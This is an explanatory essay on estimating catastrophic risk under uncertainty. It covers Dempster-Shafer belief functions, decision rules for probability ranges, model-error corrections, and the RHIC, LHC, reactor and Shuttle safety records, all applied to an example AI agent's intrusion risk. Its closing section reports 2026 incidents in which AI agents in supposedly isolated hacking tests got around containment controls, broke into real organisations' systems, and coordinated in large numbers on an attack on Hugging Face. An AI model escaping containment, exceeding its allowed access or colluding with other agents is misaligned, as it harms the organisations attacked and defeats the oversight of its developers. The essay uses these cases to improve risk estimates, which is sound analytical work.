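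Policymakers need to see Belief as well as Plausibility, because Plausibility alone can mislead. Lohn expects that alarmingly high Plausibility values may lead to more aggressive policy. But for the expert with [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], the Plausibility of catastrophe is 99.7% and the Plausibility of no catastrophe is 99.9%. Both are high because he knows so little.

Suppose an assessor gives the example question the triplet [0.05, 0.60, 0.35]. Belief in a serious intrusion is 5%, and its Plausibility is 40%. Under an interpretation that Flage and colleagues take from the statistician Glenn Shafer, the 5% means that the evidence for an intrusion is as strong as the word of a witness who has a 5% chance of being reliable.

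### Dempster's rule

Dempster's rule combines independent sources. An analyst multiplies every weight from one source by every weight from the other and assigns each product to whatever the two statements have in common. For example, "intrusion" and "unknown" together count as "intrusion". The products of contradictory statements add up to the conflict, K. The analyst discards these and divides the rest by 1 − K, so that the weights again add up to 1. The combined weight of a statement A is

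m(A) = [Σ m₁(X) × m₂(Y)] / (1 − K),

where the sum covers every pair X and Y whose common part is exactly A.

Suppose the company's tests led to the triplet [0.05, 0.60, 0.35], and an outside security team gives [0.20, 0.30, 0.50]. The conflict is 0.05 × 0.30 + 0.60 × 0.20, or 0.135. The products that support an intrusion are

0.05 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.50 + 0.35 × 0.20 = 0.105,

and the combined Belief is 0.105 / 0.865, or 12%. The table compares this with two other rules that Lohn describes. Yager's rule adds the conflict to ignorance instead of discarding it. Logarithmic pooling takes a geometric mean of the weights and suits assessors who have interpreted the same evidence differently.

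| | Intrusion | No intrusion | Unknown | Belief to Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 5% to 40% |
| Security team | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 20% to 70% |
| Dempster's rule | 0.12 | 0.68 | 0.20 | 12% to 32% |
| Yager's rule | 0.105 | 0.585 | 0.31 | 10.5% to 41.5% |
| Logarithmic pooling | 0.11 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 11% to 55% |

If the security team had reread only the company's test logs, Dempster's rule would count the same evidence twice and make the range too narrow.

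The result also depends on what experts mean by a single figure. In another of Lohn's examples, two experts are 15% and 20% confident of a catastrophe. If both assign their remaining weight to ignorance, Dempster's rule gives a combined Belief of 32%. If both assign it to no catastrophe happening, the rule gives 4.2%. An analyst who has only the 15% and 20% figures can't know which result is right.

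### Zadeh's counterexample

The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh devised a case in which Dempster's rule gives a startling answer. *Zadeh Example*, a guide to software for these calculations, describes two doctors who disagree about a patient. One assigns 0.99 to meningitis and 0.01 to a brain tumour, and the other assigns 0.99 to concussion and 0.01 to a brain tumour. When the two opinions are combined using the rule, the result is certainty that the patient has a brain tumour.

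Each doctor gave the other's main diagnosis a weight of zero, so the tumour is the only diagnosis that neither excluded. The conflict K is 0.9999, and dividing the remaining 0.0001 by 1 − K gives the tumour a weight of 1. Multiplying ordinary probabilities would give the same result. This result would be right if neither doctor ever wrongly excluded a diagnosis, but it is much more likely that one of them has made a mistake.

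The table shows the results of applying several repairs to the doctors' opinions. Discounting moves part of each doctor's weight to ignorance before applying Dempster's rule. Here it moves 10%, assuming each doctor is 90% reliable. The disjunctive rule assumes only that at least one doctor is right. Proportional redistribution returns each piece of the conflicting weight to the diagnoses that caused the conflict.

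| Method | Meningitis | Concussion | Tumour | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster's rule | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Yager's rule | 0% | 0% | 0.01% | 99.99% |
| Discounting, then Dempster's rule | 47% | 47% | 1% | 5% |
| Disjunctive rule | 0% | 0% | 0.01% | 99.99% |
| Proportional redistribution | 50% | 50% | 0.03% | 0% |

The disjunctive rule assigns 98% of the weight to "meningitis or concussion", which is more informative than the complete ignorance that Yager's rule leaves. *Zadeh Example* gets the same result with Dempster's rule by modelling the case as a small network.

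*Imprecise Belief Fusion Facing a DST Benchmark Problem* (2024) criticises the proportional rules as ad hoc. It also describes a related fault in Dempster's rule, which can combine two equally reliable sources and return the opinion of one unchanged. For example, if one doctor rules out a tumour, and a colleague puts 0.7 on a tumour and leaves 0.3 open, the result is the first doctor's opinion.

Discounting seems the best of these repairs because it addresses the likely cause of the problem, which is that a fallible source claimed certainty. However, someone has to choose the 90% figure. Lohn acknowledges that having several rules with different and sometimes strange results is an important shortcoming. This shortcoming matters less when the sources mostly agree. For the example agent, Dempster's and Yager's rules give almost the same Belief.

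### A probability with a knowledge rating

When knowledge is poor, Flage and colleagues recommend keeping the exact probability and describing the knowledge behind it. They rate that knowledge as weak if any one of these is true: the assumptions are strong simplifications, reliable data are missing, experts disagree, or nobody understands the process well. The knowledge is strong only if the assumptions are very reasonable, reliable data are plentiful, experts broadly agree, and the models predict accurately. Anything in between is medium.

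The example agent's 11% would rate as weak because it is based on ten earlier agents and the developers' opinion of a filter, and because the three experts' estimates ranged from 1% to 30%. Almost any new AI design would get the same rating, so the rating wouldn't help a company choose between two designs.

The analyst can learn more by also estimating how much the result would change if each assumption were wrong. For instance, if a study of a chemical plant assumes that leaking gas ignites at once, she would also calculate the expected deaths if ignition took 30 seconds. An assumption is critical if it has weak support and a departure from it would greatly increase the risk. For the example agent, the assumption about the filter is critical, but the number of tasks is not, because it is on record.

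### One choice the range settles and one it leaves open

Denœux (2018) explains in *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* that Belief and Plausibility are the lowest and highest probabilities compatible with a given set of weights. Under this interpretation, the company's own triplet puts the example agent's risk between 5% and 40%. Lohn cautions that the interpretation can fail after an analyst has combined conflicting sources.

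Suppose a serious intrusion would cost the company $10 million. For $100,000, it could have a person approve the agent's riskiest commands, which would halve the chance of an intrusion. This would save $250,000 on average if the original risk is 5% and $2 million if it is 40%. Both amounts exceed the $100,000 cost, so the company should pay for the approvals even without a more exact probability.

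Suppose it can't add the approvals and has to decide whether to release the agent at all. A year's use would earn $1.5 million before the cost of any intrusion, so release is worthwhile if the risk is below 15%. The expected result ranges from a gain of $1 million to a loss of $2.5 million, so the range isn't enough to decide whether to release the agent.

Converting the triplet into one number doesn't settle the decision, because the result depends on the method. Lohn's formula gives 0.05 / 0.65, or 7.7%, which favours release. The pignistic transformation, which Philippe Smets proposed for making decisions, divides ignorance equally among the possible outcomes. It gives 0.05 + 0.35 / 2, or 22.5%, which counts against release. If the analyst splits "no intrusion" into "no attempt" and "failed attempt", the same method gives 16.7%. Denœux reports that other ways of dividing the outcomes can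 give results across the whole range from Belief to Plausibility.

### Does a decision need a single probability?

Bayesians reply that the company can't avoid taking a position, because if it releases the agent, it acts as if the risk were below 15%. The statistician Leonard Savage showed that anyone whose choices meet certain consistency conditions acts as if they had a single subjective probability and maximised expected value. Critics dispute whether those conditions are reasonable, but breaking them can lead to losses.

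Suppose an insurer offers to pay the company $10 million after a serious intrusion, for a premium of $1 million. One manager decides about the release and another about the insurance, and each uses the probability in the range that is worst for that decision. At 40%, the release loses $2.5 million on average, so the first manager refuses it. At 5%, the insurance pays back half its premium on average, so the second manager refuses it. Together, the two deals would have earned $500,000 whether or not an intrusion happened. Managers who shared a single probability would never refuse both, because the release is worthwhile below 15% and the insurance is worthwhile above 10%.

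Defenders of ranges can answer that the company should compare whole plans, and release with insurance then has the best worst case. That works if someone can oversee all the decisions at once. (The insurance protects only the company's money, and does nothing for the people whose data the agent reads.)

Bayesians also have a way to express ignorance. A person who knows nothing about a coin can write her probability of heads as 1/2, and one who has seen 100 heads in 200 tosses can write 100/200. After one more head, the first probability becomes 2/3 and the second becomes 101/201, or 50.2%. As Flage and colleagues point out, this also takes two numbers, like a range, so the two approaches are more alike than they may seem.

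Some Bayesians hold that "probability is perfect" and that only the methods of eliciting it need work. Flage and colleagues think this is defensible when the same person assesses the risk and makes the decision. But analysts usually assess risks for other decision-makers, who need to know what the probability is based on. Alternatives to probability have still not gained broad acceptance among risk analysts. Flage and colleagues cite Roger Cooke's observation that these alternatives became popular in AI research in the 1980s and then declined.

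### Decision rules for ranges

*Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) compares decision rules that work directly with a range of probabilities. In its example, a player chooses one of six bets on a coin whose probability of heads is between 28% and 70%.

| Bet | Gain on heads | Gain on tails | Expected gain | Rules that keep the bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
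| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.12 to 2.80 | E-admissibility, maximality, interval dominance |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 1.20 to 2.88 | Best case, E-admissibility, maximality, interval dominance |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.28 to 2.70 | E-admissibility, maximality, interval dominance |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.25 to 2.30 | None |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | Worst case, maximality, interval dominance |
| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 | 0.93 to 2.78 | Interval dominance |

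The worst-case rule chooses the bet with the highest lower limit on expected payoff, and the best-case rule chooses the bet with the highest upper limit. E-admissibility keeps every bet that is best for at least one probability in the range. Maximality drops a bet only if some other bet is better at every probability in the range. Interval dominance drops a bet only if its upper limit is below another bet's lower limit.

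The worst-case rule picks bet 5, although it isn't the best choice at any probability. Even at 40%, where its rivals are weakest, bets 2 and 3 both have an expected gain of 2.4. Interval dominance is too lenient, since it keeps bet 6 even though bet 1 is better throughout the range. E-admissibility avoids both faults but leaves three bets. It keeps fewer as the range narrows, whereas the worst-case rule usually selects a single bet even when the player knows nothing about the coin.

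Without insurance, releasing the agent and holding it back are both E-admissible. The company can then choose between them with the Hurwicz criterion, which weights the worst and best cases according to how cautious the company is. Release is the better option under this criterion if the worst case gets a weight below about 29%, which is equivalent to using a probability of intrusion below 15%. The Bayesians are therefore right that the final choice implies a position on the risk. But anyone reading the calculation can see that this position came from the company's level of caution rather than from evidence about the agent. Better evidence could make the weight unnecessary. If new tests moved more than 0.25 of the 0.35 from "unknown" to "no intrusion", Plausibility would fall below 15%, and release would be worthwhile at every probability left in the range.

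## When the calculation itself is wrong

The company's range of 5% to 40% for the example agent assumes that its staff weighed the evidence correctly. The earlier estimate of 1.35% assumes that an intrusion would follow a chain of four steps. Either figure can be badly wrong even if the arithmetic is right. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) shows how to count this possibility of model error as part of the risk.

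### A claimed risk of one in a billion

Suppose scientists calculate that a catastrophe has a probability of one in a billion. Their figure is the probability of the catastrophe if their argument is sound. If X stands for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound, the total probability is

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A).

Ord and colleagues suppose that the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. The possibility of a flaw then contributes one in a million to the total, a thousand times the scientists' own figure. If the scientists refined their calculation to one in a trillion, the total would fall by only about 0.1%.

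Anyone who relies on the original figure therefore has to defend more than the calculation. If the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the total probability of catastrophe stays below two in a billion only if the probability of catastrophe given a flaw is less than one in a million.

The correction matters most for very small probabilities. Adding 0.001 percentage points doubles a risk of 0.001% but barely changes a risk of 10%.

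### Where the extra figures come from

Suppose the assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that the example agent's chain is wrong, and that the risk of a serious intrusion is 20% in that case. Her answer to the example question is then

0.9 × 1.35% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.2%.

To estimate the chance of a flaw, Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its background theory, its model of the particular case and its calculations. The argument is sound only if all three are good enough:

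P(A) = P(theory) × P(model given theory) × P(calculation).

For the example agent, the theory might be that its behaviour in tests carries over to real work, and the model is the four-step chain. If the assessor is 95% sure of the theory, 96% sure of the model and 99% sure of the arithmetic, the probability that the argument is sound is about 90%.

Serious projects have failed in all three ways. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats it from inside. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics, but their model left out a reaction that supplied most of the energy. They predicted 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. In 1999 NASA lost a Mars spacecraft because one program gave its results in imperial units and another processed them as metric.

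Error rates in published research give a rough starting point. One study of biomedical papers estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of them if every journal faced as much scrutiny as the leading ones. The share with serious flaws is probably higher, because journals retract a paper only when its flaws are noticeable. Another study found errors in about 11% of the statistical results in a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*. Most were rounding or copying errors, so the share of results with errors that would overturn a conclusion is probably lower.

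The risk if the argument fails is usually harder to estimate, but the company can use the base rate of 20% from the ten comparable agents, or the adjusted figures of 36% and 11%. None of these depends on the chain. The table shows the total risk for each figure.

| Chance that the chain is wrong | 11% risk if it is | 20% risk if it is | 36% risk if it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.4% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
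| 10% | 2.3% | 3.2% | 4.8% |
| 30% | 4.2% | 6.9% | 11.7% |

The chance of a flaw should cover only undiscovered flaws. The assessor already knows that the chain counts only one attempt per year and one route to an intrusion, so she should correct those faults directly. But two such large omissions in a chain of only four steps suggest that 10% may be too low an estimate of the chance that it has other flaws.

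### The objection that these are guesses too

The two extra figures are partly guesses and are harder to check than arithmetic. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares AI risk with the loss of the Space Shuttle *Challenger*, argues that the engineers who warned against that launch had no large statistical trials either. Risk managers often have to work with rough, disputed probabilities based on expert judgement, because doing nothing is also a choice. This is a fair defence of using rough figures, but it doesn't make any particular figure accurate.

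People can also come to trust an invented figure. The physicist Arthur Compton reportedly said that he would have stopped the first atomic bomb test if the chance of igniting the atmosphere or the oceans had been above three in a million, and that calculations had put it slightly lower. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, found no basis for this number. The physicists who studied the danger had given good reasons why the reaction would not spread, but no probability. Hans Bethe, a leading member of the bomb project, thought that Compton had made the figure up and that it was far too high.

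The formula is therefore more useful for testing a low estimate than for producing a new one. Yudkowsky objected to multiplying two invented chances of 1 in 1,000 to get a risk for the Large Hadron Collider. His objection is a good reason not to state the risk as one in a million, but it is a much weaker defense of a claim of one in a billion. Anyone making that claim still needs a reason to believe that the danger would almost never be real even if the safety argument were flawed.

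Another objection is that an unknown flaw could just as well mean that the risk is lower than the estimate. This is possible for the example agent's base-rate estimate of 11%. But when the estimate is one in a billion, the true risk can be at most one in a billion lower, while it could be far higher.

Ord and colleagues argue that the method doesn't forbid everything, even though nobody can prove that an act like dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to destroy it, so the two possibilities cancel out. They also apply the formula to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and that people should accept the scientists' estimate of one in a billion, the total risk is still about one in ten million.

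### The collider safety reviews

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was preparing the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. The physicist Frank Wilczek remarked in print that it might produce strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter that could convert ordinary matter into more strangelets. He called a disaster "not plausible", but the media soon took up the question of safety, as *The Black Hole Case* (2009) recounts.

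Wilczek then reviewed the danger with Jaffe, Busza and a fourth physicist. *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* starts from theory. A disaster would require that strange matter be stable in bulk, that small lumps of it last long enough to do harm, that the collider be able to make them, and that they carry a negative charge. Experts considered each of these conditions unlikely.

Their other argument uses cosmic rays, fast particles that have been striking the Moon for billions of years. Iron nuclei have hit iron nuclei there about 10²⁸ times, compared with about 2 × 10¹¹ gold collisions planned for RHIC, and the Moon still exists. The comparison is imperfect because iron is lighter than gold. A strangelet made by a cosmic ray would also be moving fast and might break up in the Moon, whereas one made in a head-on collision at RHIC could be almost at rest.

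Dar, De Rujula and Heinz dealt with the difference in speed in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* by considering cosmic rays that collide with one another in space. Slow strangelets from these collisions would end up in new stars and destroy them in explosions like supernovae. From the rarity of such explosions, they derived an upper limit of 2 in 100 million for the chance of a disaster in RHIC's planned ten years. They acknowledged that someone can always invent a hypothesis that defeats such an argument. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) reports one from Adrian Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, who pointed out that strangelets lasting more than a millionth of a second but less than a million years could destroy the Earth and still decay before they reached a star.

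Kent also objected to how the physicists interpreted their limits. With six billion people alive, a risk of 2 in 100 million means 120 expected deaths, and he doubted that anyone would have approved an experiment certain to kill 120 people. Dar and colleagues had written that RHIC would be safe to run for 500 million years, but their limit allows a 63% chance that the Earth is destroyed in that time. In the first version of their review, Jaffe and colleagues had said that even limits of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent's criticism, they withdrew such reassurances and relied on the theoretical argument.

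The limits from the Moon were also weaker than they looked. At the stated risk, the Moon would still have had a 37% chance of surviving, so its survival is poor evidence against a risk of that size. The zero-failure rule gives a limit three times as high at 95% confidence. In a note added in 2015, Kent said that he had made a mistake too, by doubling one of the figures he quoted from the review.

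These errors don't mean that RHIC was dangerous. Kent stresses that an upper limit is not an estimate and that the true risk could be zero. Jaffe and colleagues point out that the assumptions that defeat the cosmic-ray argument do not make strangelets any more likely. In the formula's terms, the critics showed that P(not A) was considerable for the cosmic-ray argument, but the theoretical argument still gave reason to think that P(X given not A) was small.

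Another flaw came to light five years after RHIC started running. In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) observed that people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, however often planets are destroyed. The Earth's survival is therefore weak evidence that such disasters are rare. The survival of other planets and of old stars avoids this problem for strangelets and black holes, but not for a disaster that would spread through space at the speed of light, so for that case they reasoned from the Earth's age. If such disasters were common, most civilisations would have arisen on planets older than ours. They concluded that colliders carry a risk of less than one in a trillion per year.

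Kent replied in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* that this correction was also mistaken. If planets face a constant risk of destruction after they form, the Earth's formation date gives no information about the size of that risk. The inference would work only if the same disasters prevented planets from forming, which he considered implausible for most of the dangers discussed. He also noted that the trillion came from assuming that natural collisions are at least 1,000 times as likely as colliders to cause a disaster, while the most cautious assumptions gave a factor of only 10.

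For the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), physicists arranged several arguments so that each would still apply if the previous one failed. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) first argue in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* that any microscopic black hole would decay at once. If it did not, it would probably carry an electric charge. Cosmic rays would already have made such black holes, which would have stopped and collected inside the Earth and the Sun, with no visible effect so far. If the black holes were both stable and neutral, the fast ones made by cosmic rays could pass through the Earth, but very dense stars would have stopped them. Any that grew quickly enough to threaten the Earth would have destroyed those stars long ago.

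If three arguments each have a 1% chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, the chance that all three are flawed is one in a million. But as with the example agent's safeguards, a single shared mistake could invalidate them all. Kent had warned about this kind of overlap in the RHIC safety arguments, because the cosmic-ray limits also rest on theoretical assumptions.

Ord and colleagues praised the layered argument for the LHC but did not think it settled the question. Suppose society would accept 1,000 expected deaths, and the whole safety argument has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed. The chance of a disaster if the argument is flawed would then have to be below 0.15%, and they saw no adequate argument for such a low figure. Physicists could reply that a disaster requires several unlikely things at once, which is a reason to expect a low probability but does not establish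 how low it is. Michelangelo Mangano, an author of the LHC review, once spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) objects that a number this small means little when the chance of an error in the reasoning behind it is so much larger.

Both colliders have since run without a disaster, which we would expect whether the risk was one in a million or one in a billion. Each new machine still needs its own analysis. In *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*, Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016) examined a proposed collider with about seven times the LHC's energy and included ways that black holes could form in space which earlier studies had not considered.

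### Reactors and the Space Shuttle

Engineers' estimates of less extreme risks are easier to compare with what happened. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which used fault trees, put the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. Part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in 1979, a core melted at Chernobyl in 1986, and three cores melted at Fukushima in 2011.

By then, the world's reactors had run for about 14,500 years in total. At the study's rate, the chance of three or more such accidents in that time was about 4%. This suggests that the rate was too low for the world's reactors, but the study had examined two American reactors, and Chernobyl had a very different Soviet design. American power reactors have run for roughly 5,000 years with one such accident. The study's rate gives a 22% chance of at least one in that time, so the American record is consistent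 with it. The record is also consistent with any constant rate from about 1 in 900 to 1 in 200,000 per year.

Counting accidents also requires judgement. An analyst can count Fukushima as three core meltdowns or as one accident, because a single tsunami disabled the cooling of all three reactors. Treating the meltdowns as independent failures would lead to too strong a conclusion.

The Space Shuttle provides a clearer test. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the *Challenger* accident, found that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at about 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. NASA lost two Shuttles in 135 flights, *Challenger* in 1986 and *Columbia* in 2003. The chance of two or more losses in that many flights is 39% if the risk per flight is 1 in 100, but less than one in a million if it is 1 in 100,000.

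Before the first flight, someone who was 90% confident in the managers' figure and 10% confident in the engineers' should have estimated a 7.5% chance of at least one loss in 135 flights, compared with 0.13% using the managers' figure alone. *Challenger* broke up on the programme's 25th flight. That one accident should have reduced their confidence in the managers' figure from 90% to about 1%.

Two losses are still too few to estimate the risk precisely. They are consistent with a risk anywhere from about 1 in 560 to 1 in 19 per flight, and they fit a risk of 1 in 50 only about twice as well as a risk of 1 in 200. The risk also changed, since NASA redesigned the booster joints after *Challenger*, and *Columbia* was lost to a different fault. A few failures can show that an estimate is a thousand times too low, but not that it is off by a factor of two.

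### Test environments that were not isolated

Developers often test an AI agent's hacking skills in an environment that is supposed to have no connection to outside systems, but in July 2026 two developers disclosed that such isolation had failed. If the isolation holds, the agent cannot break into a real company during the test, so P(X given A) is zero. The entire risk is therefore the chance that the isolation fails, multiplied by the chance of an intrusion if it does.

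Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes hacking exercises in which the company told its models that they had no internet access. The models did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing company. In six test runs, models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations, which they mostly took to be part of the exercise. The earliest incidents dated from April, but neither company noticed the open connection until a review in late July. The two organisations Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions either, so the months without an alarm were poor evidence that the models were isolated from the internet.

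Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs, of which about 1 in 23,500 led to an intrusion. To estimate how often the premise of isolation is false, an analyst would have to count environments instead of runs, because runs in the same environment share its settings and one mistake can affect thousands of them. The intrusion rate would also leave out any case where a model had a connection but never used it.

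OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, then entered parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In late May, one team at OpenAI had seen an agent reach the internet without permission. When the company dealt with a related security incident in early July, it did not yet understand what the May event meant for containment, and it resumed the tests.

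The assumption that the agents would act independently also failed. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. These counts are approximate because the investigators had to rely heavily on often unreliable AI agents to analyse the records. But the counts would have to be enormously wrong for the assumption of independence to hold. If 1,200 agents each had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of joining an attack, the chance of ten or more joining would be less than one in a million.

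The company behind the example agent can use these incidents to improve its guess of 10%. It could inspect a sample of its test environments for open connections. If 2 out of 40 had one, its estimate for that fault would be 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.6% to 17%. Such an inspection could have caught the mistake at Anthropic, but it would not measure how often an agent can break out of a correctly set up environment. That chance depends on the agent's abilities, and an agent able to break out is probably also better at breaking into other systems. The company should therefore raise both extra figures in the formula when it releases a more capable version, even if the inspection results stay the same.
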